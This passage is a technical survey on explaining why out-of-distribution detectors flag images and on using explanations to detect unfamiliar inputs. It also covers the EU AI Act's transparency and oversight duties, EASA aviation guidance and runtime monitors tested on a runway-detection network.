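An operator may understand a flag more easily by looking at a nearest example, which is the most similar training image, or a prototype, which is an image representing a typical member of a class. Sevyeri and colleagues mention a detector for medical scans that uses an additional network of prototypes.

Whether such a comparison is faithful depends on the detector. A nearest-neighbour detector scores an image by its distances to the closest training images, so showing those images reveals part of the calculation. The Mahalanobis distance uses class means, so a training image close to the mean is a reasonable prototype. An energy detector does not compare the image with any other. Its operator can still use the nearest example, as Hornauer and Belagiannis's decoder does in training, but learns more from it about the data than about the detector. Two images can also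 have similar features without looking alike to a person, especially if one is unfamiliar.

A counterfactual image explains the flag more precisely by showing what would have to change for the detector to accept the image. For a scratched metal part, it might be the same photograph with the scratch removed. Autoencoders and diffusion models can produce candidates because they tend to replace an anomaly with something normal. A candidate is a counterfactual for a given detector only if that detector accepts it. It should also change as little else as possible, or the operator can't tell which change mattered.

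The smallest pixel change that would get a flagged image accepted is usually a poor explanation of why it was flagged. ODIN raises the softmax score by shifting every pixel slightly, and a similar shift might get the image accepted without any visible difference. A useful counterfactual must therefore also look realistic, so it partly reflects the generating model's learned distribution of normal images.

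### Which rule was broken

For some objects, people already know which properties belong together. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, use this knowledge for German road signs. One network predicts the type of sign, a second its colour and a third its shape. A set of rules then checks whether the three answers are compatible:

$$\text{stop sign} \rightarrow \text{red} \wedge \text{octagon}$$

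The three networks can produce 1,720 combinations of type, colour and shape, but only 43 are valid, one for each type of sign. The detector flags any invalid combination. For a valid one, it adds up the networks' softmax scores and compares the sum with a threshold. An extended version has a fourth network, trained with outliers, that decides whether the image shows a road sign.

Four examples show what the rules can explain:

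| Image | Predicted type | Colour and shape | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a sign | "Priority road", 100% | Red square | Flagged: this sign should be yellow |
| Partly covered sign | "Keep right", 96% | Yellow square | Flagged: this sign should be a blue circle |
| Not a sign | "Priority road", 100% | Yellow square | Flagged only because the fourth network found no sign |
| Not a sign | "Keep left", 96% | Blue circle | Accepted, because the fourth network also made a mistake |

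The covered sign was familiar, and the networks recognised its colour and shape correctly, so the broken rule exposed a wrong label. Standard OOD tests would count this flag as a false alarm. The method can also explain a miss, as in the last row, where the operator can see that the networks classified the object as a round blue sign.

On five sets of unrelated images, the rules and softmax scores together had an FPR@95 of 0.60%, compared with 0.99% for the same three networks without rules and 2.54% for the first network's softmax score. Part of the improvement therefore comes from using three networks. Textures and pictures of rooms are also easy to distinguish from road signs, so these results are little evidence of how the method would perform on damaged or foreign signs.

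The method did worse on photographs of primates, where the rules came from a hierarchy of species (a gibbon is a lesser ape, and a lesser ape is an ape). Its AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.950 for softmax and 0.996 for ViM. Eight networks had to give compatible answers, so an error by any one of them could cause a false alarm. If each were right 98% of the time and erred independently, all eight would be right on only 85% of images. Many of the false alarms were still useful warnings, because the classifier had mislabeled 46.8% of the familiar images that broke a rule, while its overall error rate was 18.6%.

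An engineer can read the rules, check them for gaps and add new ones without retraining the networks. Adding a rule can never make the detector accept an image that broke an earlier rule. But an explanation based on rules is only as reliable as the network predictions behind it. "The sign is red" means that a network predicted red, and that network is as hard to inspect as any other.

### What kind of shift

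An operator may care more about what to do with a flagged image than about its details. A noisy image may need cleaning, a corrupted one can be discarded, and a new kind of object may be worth adding to the training set. Jaziri and colleagues found that ordinary detection scores distinguish such cases poorly. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the scores of different kinds of OOD images overlapped heavily for every detector they tested. Mirrored and adversarial images scored close to familiar ones, and butterflies and handwritten digits scored lower.

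DISC, a diffusion-based method, keeps a vector of measurements for each image, and different measurements pick up different shifts. For a diffusion model trained on butterflies, a measure of local structure separated mirrored and partly blacked-out images from normal ones, while a measure based on a trained network's features responded more to CIFAR images.

Jaziri and colleagues trained a small network to identify the kind of shift, using vectors from labelled examples of each kind. For CIFAR-10, the kinds were adversarial images, mirrored images, images with 20% of their pixels blacked out, butterflies and digits. They also sorted the vectors into clusters without labels, but gave the algorithm the number of kinds. The table gives the share of images assigned to the correct kind.

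| Input | CIFAR-10, with labels | CIFAR-10, clusters | ImageNet, with labels | ImageNet, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 43.1% | 41.6% | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| Mahalanobis score | 49.6% | 49.4% | 19.0% | 18.7% |
| All existing scores together | 70.8% | 49.1% | 33.7% | 23.4% |
| DISC | 71.3% | 51.2% | 62.0% | 47.8% |

On CIFAR-10, combining the existing scores worked almost as well as DISC, so most of the gain came from using more than one score. On ImageNet, the diffusion model's measurements made a large difference, but more than a third of the answers were wrong even with labelled examples.

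The labels in this test are mostly names of datasets, and a network that recognises handwritten digits hasn't necessarily learned what new classes have in common. It also has the same problem as the cat-dog classifier, because it must assign every shift to one of the kinds it knows. It would therefore mislabel any type of damage absent from its training examples.

### A stop sign with a sticker

Suppose a camera photographs a stop sign with a yellow sticker over part of the lettering. The classifier labels the sign "stop" with a probability of 0.98, and the detector flags the image. The table shows invented outputs of the kind an operator might see.

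| Explanation | Output | What the operator could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the label | The edge of the octagon is bright | The outline supports "stop"; the cause of the flag is unknown |
| Map of the detection score | The sticker is bright | The sticker probably lowered the score |
| Concepts | "White letters" scores 2 instead of the usual 7; "octagon" is normal | Part of the lettering is missing |
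| Nearest example | A clean stop sign in similar light | The sign normally has no yellow patch |
| Counterfactual | The same photograph without the sticker, which the detector accepts | Removing the sticker would be enough |
| Rule | Type "stop", shape "octagon", colour "yellow" | The predicted colour is wrong for a stop sign |
| Type of shift | "Partly covered" | The sign needs cleaning; the classifier needs no new class |

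Small changes to the scene would alter these outputs. With a smaller sticker, the colour network would probably output "red", and no rule would be broken. If the sticker made the classifier label the sign as a speed limit, the rules would be more useful, because the shape network could still detect an octagon, whereas a speed-limit sign is round. The map of the label might then mark the sticker as well.

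None of the outputs shows that the label is right. The operator can see that the sign still means "stop" and may decide that the flag was unnecessary, or may want every altered sign reported. The operator should also check that the counterfactual changed only the sticker before blaming it. If the image model also sharpened a blurred photograph, the blur may have caused the flag, in which case cleaning the sign would not prevent another flag.

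## Using explanations to detect unfamiliar images

Explanations of a classifier's output can help detect unfamiliar images, as well as describe why a detector flagged them. If a classifier labels an ordinary photograph of a cat "cat", a map of the regions that influenced the label will usually mark parts of the cat, but if it labels an airplane "cat", the map may mark nothing in particular. Several detectors therefore measure how closely an explanation resembles those for familiar images. These methods all rely on the assumption that unfamiliar images produce unusual explanations.

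### Abnormal gradients and missing parts

Many attribution maps use the gradient of the predicted class's logit at each position in the feature maps. According to *GAIA* (2023), far fewer of these gradients are exactly zero for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, especially in deeper layers. Its first score, GAIA-Z, uses the share $r_k$ of positions in feature map $k$ with a non-zero gradient:

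$$S_{\text{GAIA-Z}} = -\sqrt{\sum_k r_k^2}$$

The sum covers all the maps in the chosen layers. Suppose there are two maps with four positions each, and only one position, in the first map, has a non-zero gradient. The shares are then 0.25 and 0, and the score is −0.25. If the shares are instead 1 and 0.5, the score is −1.12, and the image looks less familiar.

*GAIA* justifies this with a proof that a feature whose gradient is always zero should receive no importance, but the proof doesn't explain why unfamiliar images have fewer zeros. In a ReLU network, a gradient is normally zero when every route from that position to the logit passes through a unit that outputs zero. GAIA-Z therefore largely measures which units are active, not whether a person could make sense of the resulting map.

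The second score, GAIA-A, uses the average gradient of each feature map. Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, weights each map by this average, which tends to be more extreme for unfamiliar images. GAIA-A combines the gradients for all classes and divides each average by the square root of a similar average from the last feature maps. The table gives the average FPR@95 over five OOD datasets for the CIFAR networks and four for ImageNet.

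| Familiar data and network | Softmax | Energy | ASH | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 50.6% | 39.8% | 26.4% | 3.3% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 46.3% | 40.1% | 40.0% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 80.7% | 29.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 81.3% | 81.6% | 79.8% | 38.6% | 36.3% |
| ImageNet-1K, BiT-S | 77.0% | 71.0% | 32.2% | 52.9% | 37.4% |

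The gains on CIFAR are large, but most of the test images are far-OOD (house numbers, scenes and textures). On Tiny ImageNet, the set most like the training images, GAIA-Z did worse than softmax with both Wide ResNets (53.3% against 50.1%, and 87.1% against 76.9%).

Both scores require choosing which layers to use, although *GAIA* describes the scores as having no settings to tune. GAIA-Z got its best result on CIFAR-10 with all four blocks of the network, but on ImageNet, using all four raised the FPR@95 to 63.3%, from 52.9% with the last block alone. The method also works less well on transformers.

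*Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023) presents CODE, a method that detects unfamiliar images using reasons a person can inspect. For each class, CODE learns a few small filters, usually four, that respond to recurring parts such as a wing or a wheel. Training encourages each filter to respond to a single small region and discourages several filters from responding to the same one. The method needs no part labels and leaves the classifier unchanged.

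For a new image, $H_{c,i}$ is the strongest response of filter $i$ for class $c$. CODE compares it with the mean $\mu_{c,i}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{c,i}$ over that class's training images, averages over the class's $m$ filters and weights the classes by their softmax probabilities:

$$S_{\text{CODE}} = \sum_c p_c\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{sig}\!\left(\frac{H_{c,i}-\mu_{c,i}}{\sigma_{c,i}}\right)$$

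The function $\mathrm{sig}(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1. A part that responds at its mean strength gets 0.5, and one that responds three standard deviations below the mean gets 0.05. An airplane labelled "cat" will score close to zero if it has nothing like ears or whiskers. An operator can see which parts are present, each next to a training image that shows a typical example, and which are missing.

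CODE detects unfamiliar images slightly less well than the softmax baseline. Averaged over OpenOOD's four familiar datasets, its AUROC was 0.800 on near-OOD images and 0.868 on far-OOD images. Softmax scored 0.819 and 0.879, and nearest neighbours scored 0.869 and 0.924. CODE beat softmax on near-OOD images for ImageNet (0.766 against 0.693). Its main advantage is therefore the explanation it provides, though Xu-Darme and colleagues had not yet tested whether users benefit from it.

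They also designed a test that needs no second dataset. They applied increasing noise, blur, darkening or rotation to familiar images and measured the rank correlation between the strength of the change and the average score. With correlations in the expected direction counted as positive, CODE averaged 0.75, ViM 0.69 and softmax 0.54. On ImageNet, softmax confidence tended to rise as noise increased.

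The result of this test depends only on the order of the averages, however small the differences. A detector whose average score fell from 0.500 to 0.499 and then to 0.498 would get a perfect result while separating almost none of the images. The test also measures sensitivity to covariate shift, not to new classes.

### The size and route of an explanation

Another possible sign of unfamiliarity is how much of the image the classifier needs to keep its label. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define an explanation as a set $A$ of pixels that guarantees the label $f(x)$ even if all the others change slightly:

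$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever } x'_A = x_A \text{ and } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i \notin A$$

VeriX+ ranks the pixels by how much each could affect the prediction and tries to release them in batches, starting with the least important. A verification program checks whether any permitted change to the released pixels could alter the label. At the end, no remaining pixel can be released without losing the guarantee that the label stays the same, though a different, smaller set of pixels may give the same guarantee. A larger number of remaining pixels is taken as a sign that the image is less familiar.

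Explanation size measures how easily small changes to the pixels could overturn the label. This depends partly on the gap between the top two logits, as the softmax probability does. For example, suppose a linear classifier takes four pixels, and small changes to them can reduce the gap by up to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. If the gap is 1.1, VeriX+ can release the last three pixels, which together can reduce it by only 1.0, so the explanation has one pixel. If the gap is 0.4, VeriX+ can release only the last pixel, so the explanation has three.

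Wu and colleagues tested a tiny convolutional network for handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers of four filters each. They used 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, all cropped to the same size and converted to grey. Explanation size separated the digits from the photographs with an AUROC of 0.93 and from the traffic signs with 0.98, both better than the softmax baseline. Photographs and traffic signs are very easy to tell from digits, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work on harder cases, such as a fox shown to a cat-dog classifier.

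Explanations were also larger when the classifier was wrong about familiar images. For a fully connected digit classifier, they averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. Explanation size is therefore useful for catching errors, but a large explanation doesn't necessarily indicate a new kind of object. VeriX+ is also slow, taking an average of 42 seconds per image on the convolutional digit network and about six minutes on a small CIFAR-10 network.

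Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, instead use paths through the network. Their method, ADCP, defines a path as one unit from each layer, where a unit in a convolutional layer is the average of one feature map. An image's path is a short list of activation values. For each class, ADCP fits a boundary around the training images' values, much as Deep SVDD does with a network's outputs. It scores new images by their position relative to the boundary.

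To find a good path, ADCP starts with random units and repeatedly replaces one of them. It keeps the change if the new path catches more anomalies at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. After 5,000 attempts, it stores the path and starts again, until it has 21 paths per class. These paths then vote on each new image.

With a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, ADCP had an FPR@95 of 0.7% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 69.7% for softmax. But Zhao and colleagues had used Tiny ImageNet images to choose the paths, and the normal images for this step also came from a test set. House numbers are a fairer test because they weren't used to choose the paths. On these images, the FPR@95 was 8.8% for ADCP, 13.0% for the best earlier method they tested and 61.3% for softmax.

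These paths are also weak explanations. ADCP chooses units because their values distinguish normal images from anomalies, not because they cause the label. It works more like a feature-based detector that has learned from examples which features to use.

### Disagreement between explanations

Explanations can also vary by an unusual amount. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) studied this with voltage signals. Their convolutional network distinguishes 15 kinds of disturbance, such as a temporary drop in voltage, from a normal signal.

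One method places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, draws 100 sets of weights from it and computes an explanation with each. It replaces one cycle of the signal at a time with zeros and measures how far the probability of the class falls. The 100 resulting maps show how much the explanation depends on the exact weights. Explaining one signal this way requires 7,400 passes through the network.

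The maps varied more on field recordings than on synthetic signals, and also varied more under heavy noise. At the strongest noise level, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 12.4%, and the average width of the band containing the middle 90% of the explanations rose from 0.117 to 0.155. At a moderate noise level, accuracy fell to 30%, but the standard deviation of the explanations was still 0.046, the same as on clean signals.

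Chen and colleagues also computed these maps for the correct class, which would not be available to a detector in use. Added noise is a covariate shift, so these measurements don't show whether a new kind of disturbance would make the explanations disagree.

### A new object with the usual evidence

The assumption behind all these methods fails when an unfamiliar object has the features the classifier normally uses to recognize a known class. Suppose CODE has learned four parts for "dog": pointed ears, a muzzle, fur and legs. A fox has all four. If the fox's responses are 0.2, 0, −0.1 and 0.1 standard deviations from the dog averages, the four values are 0.55, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.52, which average slightly above 0.51. A dog with exactly average responses gets 0.50. If both images have the same softmax probabilities and cat filter responses, the fox therefore looks slightly more familiar than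 the dog.

The explanation can be completely faithful in this case, since the classifier did label the fox "dog" because of its ears, muzzle, fur and legs. A more accurate explanation method would only identify the same features.

The other methods can fail in the same way. If the fox and a dog produce identical activations from some layer onwards, they also get the same part scores and the same gradients with respect to those activations. The overlap of dog and cat features that Li and colleagues found is therefore also a problem for explanation-based detectors. VeriX+ works with pixels, so its explanations for the two images may differ, but the explanation for a fox that the network robustly labels "dog" would still contain few pixels.

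Zhao and colleagues tested an earlier method, EffPath, which records the units and connections that support the predicted label and compares them with the usual ones for that class. With a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, EffPath detected only 0.04% of meaningless "fooling images" at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. They explain that when the network assigns an anomaly a high probability, its path resembles a normal one.

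Yet a detector that used the activation values of units taken from EffPath's paths caught all of the fooling images. The paths looked normal despite abnormal values along them, so comparing only which units support the label missed information that was still in the network. Using the values would not help in the constructed fox example, where they are normal too.

The explanation for a familiar image can also be unusual. CODE may flag a cat photographed from behind because its eyes and whiskers are not visible. Chen and colleagues found that a network with three different sets of weights correctly labelled the same signal as a combination of flicker and a voltage drop each time, but whether the flicker, the drop or both supported the label depended on the weights. An unusual explanation can therefore reflect the particular network rather than the input.

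### Explanations that depend on unfamiliar images

Explanation methods may also be affected by OOD inputs. An occlusion method, for example, tests whether a dog's muzzle matters to the classification by covering the muzzle with a grey square and running the classifier again. The training set probably contains no dogs with grey squares on their faces, so the method relies on the network's response to an unfamiliar image.

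Suppose covering a dog's muzzle with a square lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.40, and covering an equally large patch of grass lowers it to 0.45. Most of the effect then probably comes from the square rather than from hiding the muzzle. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) raises the same concern about tests that judge explanations by deleting or inserting pixels, since the output may change merely because the network never saw such images in training.

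If the map explains a detection score, it may show where a grey square looks most out of place, which may differ from what made the original image unusual. VeriX+ avoids large grey squares by limiting the size of each change, but its guarantee covers every combination of small changes, including adversarial ones that a camera would almost never produce.

A replacement can also be too similar to what it covers. Chen and colleagues' maps located power interruptions poorly. The top-ranked parts of the map had an average overlap with the true location of 0.38 for interruptions, compared with 0.67 for voltage drops, where 1 is a perfect match. An interruption is a stretch of almost zero voltage, so replacing it with zeros changes very little, even though it is the reason for the label. Covering a black sticker with a black square would likewise have little effect.

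### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) proposes a test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar images. An attribution method first ranks the pixels of every image by importance. The experimenter removes the same share of top-ranked pixels from each training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has learned from images with missing pixels, such images are no longer unfamiliar to it.

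If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the new network could not get from the remaining pixels. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and each percentage of pixels removed, to account for random differences between networks. They also checked the procedure on artificial data where they knew which inputs were informative. Accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed, the point at which the informative ones began to be removed too.

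If accuracy does not fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the removed pixels may have been redundant. Suppose a network recognises cars by the left headlight, and an attribution method correctly marks it. A new network trained on images without the left headlight can learn to use the right one and be just as accurate. The test would then score a correct explanation poorly. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until all redundant inputs are removed, and *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes correlated features as a source of wrong evaluations.

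The headlight example also shows that ROAR evaluates a different network from the one that produced the explanation. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this objection and concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. This helps in comparing attribution methods, but an operator wants to know which features of a particular image a particular network used.

Retraining for every method and every share of removed pixels also takes a lot of computation, so *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* ran ROAR only on CIFAR-10. With three attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. It fell earlier with the others, including InputIBA. Smoothing InputIBA's maps brought its result level with those of the two best methods, whose maps were already smooth.

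This suggests that the shape of a map affects its result, probably because neighbouring pixels contain similar information. If a map marks scattered pixels, the retrained network can infer the missing values from their neighbours, whereas a smooth map removes whole regions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps and recommends more cautious benchmarking.

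The bias also affects ROAD (remove and debias), a later test by Rong and colleagues that needs 99% less computation than retraining. According to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, they found that ROAR ranks attribution methods differently depending on whether the experimenter removes the most or the least relevant pixels first.

Retraining is an especially poor way to check why a detector flagged an image. Training on images with grey squares makes grey squares familiar to the network and changes the features and logits from which a post-hoc detector computes its score. The new detector may therefore accept an image that the old one flagged, even if the explanation of the original flag was correct.

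## What law and safety engineering require of detection and explanation

An operator's wish to know why a detector flagged an image does not oblige anyone to explain it. The European Union's AI Act and European aviation guidance set general duties such as transparency and human oversight. Whether these duties require OOD detection, or an explanation for each flag, mostly has to be inferred.

### What the AI Act requires

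Many of the AI Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including some in education, hiring and credit scoring. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as a medical device.

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Article 14* (European Commission consolidated text) requires that the people who oversee a system be able to monitor it, "including in view of detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware that people tend to over-rely on it, override it, and stop the system in a safe state.

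Neither article mentions OOD detectors. The duty in Article 14 is to enable a person to detect "anomalies" in the system's operation, which may include unfamiliar inputs but need not. An automatic flag is an obvious way to do this, since a classifier's confidence often fails to reveal an unfamiliar image. But the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that other measures are enough. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

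*Article 86*, also in the European Commission's text, gives people the right to ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on an AI system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful. The right covers most Annex III systems. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. For example, if exam-monitoring software flags a student's video as unusual and the university fails the student, the university would have to explain what part the flag played and what else it considered. A heatmap of the video would not be enough by itself, but the article does not explicitly require an account of how the detector computed its score.

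The right to explanation does not normally extend to a skin-lesion classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent one. The consumer organisation BEUC wants more from the right, arguing in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, an explanation of a flag would have to help a person show that the flag was wrong.

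*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties in Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. One reason was that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

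Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, and the Omnibus does not change that date. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is uncertain how much force the right in Article 86 has before then.

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. Its recitals exclude systems that only handle quality control unrelated to safety. A camera that finds cosmetic scratches on metal parts would therefore probably not count, but one meant to prevent injuries from cracked parts might.

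### Aviation and medical devices

For most purposes, the AI Act does not apply directly to aviation. Aviation rules will instead include corresponding requirements, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its technical guidance on AI, with comments due by 12 August.

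These documents are proposals and guidance, but they show what an applicant should expect. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, including in abnormal and edge cases, and for an amount of explanation that suits the safety and operational context. It also asks how an operator will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment, and whether the human role is realistic when something goes wrong. It warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", because people may trust a system too much or too little.

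For medical devices, Anthony and colleagues say that recent US and EU guidance stresses the need to handle OOD inputs. Their sources include the US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, which set out how a manufacturer intends to modify a device after authorisation, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. These sources support the general concern but are weak evidence of a duty to flag individual images, let alone to explain each flag.

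### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Safety engineers call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain (ODD). In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compare an ODD monitor with monitors of the training distribution and the model's scope. They tested all three on YOLOv5-n, a small convolutional object detector that had to find the runway in images taken during landing.

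The operational design domain (ODD) required a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible in the image, in clear daylight and good weather. The aircraft also had to be inside a "landing cone", whose limits included a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll of up to 10 degrees either way. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with these limits. It could not check the weather because the dataset did not record it.

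The OOD monitor measured the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flagged the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. Dario and colleagues use "OOD monitor" only for methods that examine the input. They argue that if a detector uses the network's features or outputs, nobody can tell whether a flag means that the image is unusual or that the network has misinterpreted it. Most detectors in the OOD literature, including energy and the Mahalanobis distance, therefore count as model-scope monitors in their scheme. Their own model-scope monitor was a version of Outside-the-Box, with the boxes drawn around the logits of correct detections.

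The network was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. A detection counted as correct only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least 70% of their combined area. An image counted as an error if it had any false or missing detection. The table shows results as shares of all test images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

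| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement one another, because together they caught about half of the network's errors, which amounts to errors on 9.7% of all images. But the monitors also rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of all images, not far below 9.7%. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability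 of the system remains too low for safety-critical use.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the conditions the engineers designed the system for, whether or not the network gives correct results outside them. In the table, rejecting a correct result at a roll of 14 degrees counts against the monitor, although the specification requires it.

A second test added blur, noise, fog and excessive brightness to the images without changing the recorded flight data, so the ODD monitor could not detect the changes. Here are some results for the other two monitors, again as shares of all images.

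| Change to the images | Network errors | Errors caught by OOD monitor | Errors caught by model-scope monitor | Correct results rejected by OOD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, strongest | 29.3% | 28.1% | 8.0% | 66.6% |
| Gaussian noise, weakest | 31.9% | 31.9% | 3.9% | 67.9% |
| Brightness, strongest | 60.5% | 60.5% | 20.4% | 39.5% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 13.4% |

The OOD monitor caught almost every error under fog, noise and brightness because it rejected nearly every image. Under medium frosted blur it rejected 19.4% of images, about the same as in the main test (19.1%), although the network's error rate had almost doubled. Evidently this kind of blur did not shift any of the four properties far enough for the monitor to reject many more images. The model-scope monitor missed most of the errors in all four cases.

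### The case for rules and the case against

A rule about the operating domain is easy to explain. A pilot who is told "Roll is 14 degrees and the limit is 10" can check the roll on an instrument and perhaps correct it. Engineers can also verify such rules and use them in certification, but a rule about a network's internal values would mean little in a safety analysis. Checking the landing cone requires only conventional sensors, whereas the rules for German road signs depend on other networks.

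A rule can only use what the sensors measure. The operational design domain (ODD) excluded fog, yet the ODD monitor accepted foggy images because it had no weather data. Adding a weather sensor might solve this problem, but some gaps are harder to fill. For example, a rule that checks only a patient's medical data will miss ink in a photograph of the skin.

Rules also cover only conditions that someone thought to include. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often use machine learning because they can't specify the whole domain. Dang and colleagues add that a monitor's main purpose is to handle unforeseen hazards, since developers would normally include known ones in the training data. Conditions within the rules are not necessarily safe either. In the main landing test, the network was wrong on 19.6% of the images that the ODD monitor accepted.

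These objections are good reasons not to rely on rules alone, but a system can apply rules first and a learned detector afterwards, as the landing system does. The explanations should then differ in strength. The system can report a broken rule as a fact about the flight, while a flag from the learned detector may justify no more than "this image is unusual; cause unknown". Inventing a more specific reason would make people more likely to accept the flag without making it more reliable.

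### Specifying a flag that someone must explain

If a detector only had to flag inputs, its specification could consist of a score, a threshold and a permitted error rate. A duty to explain the flags adds requirements that engineers have to consider before they choose a detector. None of the legal texts lists these requirements in this form, but they follow from the need for a person to understand a flag and act on it.

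| Part of the specification | What it should contain | Landing example |
|---|---|---|
| Normality | Limits that a person can check | Roll between −10 and 10 degrees |
| Reference data | Sources, exclusions and known gaps | Synthetic images of 22 runways; no real footage |
| Output | The reason, the measured value and the available action | "Roll 14 degrees, limit 10: do not use runway position" |
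| Test | Whether people make better decisions | Pilots' responses to correct and false flags |

Normal conditions are easier to specify for an aircraft than for an image. It is possible to check whether an image is brighter than 99% of the training images, but a pilot may not know whether the sun or a faulty camera is the cause. Checking whether an image falls "outside the boxes around the logits" requires access to the network. Engineers may therefore need separate specifications for the system and its machine-learning component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes processes for specifying both the operational domain and the component's operational design domain (ODD).

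The reference data need documentation because "unlike the training images" means little to someone who doesn't know what those images showed. Only 64% of the original 12,212 training images lay within the landing cone, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest. If they had kept them, the OOD monitor might have learned to treat images from forbidden positions as in-distribution. They also trained and tested only on synthetic images, so a flag on a real photograph might reflect the difference between a rendered runway and a real one rather than a hazard.

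The output must also arrive in time. At 140 knots, an aircraft crosses the landing cone in about 75 seconds, which leaves little time to interpret a heatmap. The aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its safe state might be to abandon the approach or continue with other instruments. In EASA's most advanced category of automation, there may be no person available to respond in real time. The flag would then have to trigger a safe response automatically, and its explanation would mainly help investigators afterwards.

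### Testing whether people decide better

A display can contain an explanation and an override button without helping anyone make a better decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with more expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. An experiment is needed to show whether operators press the override button at the right times, because a checklist could only confirm that the button exists.

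The landing study measured how well the monitors rejected errors but did not involve pilots, and the studies of the explainable detectors CODE and ACE did not include tests with users either. Evidence that an explanation is faithful to the detector can't replace such tests, because an operator may misunderstand a faithful explanation or have no time to use it.

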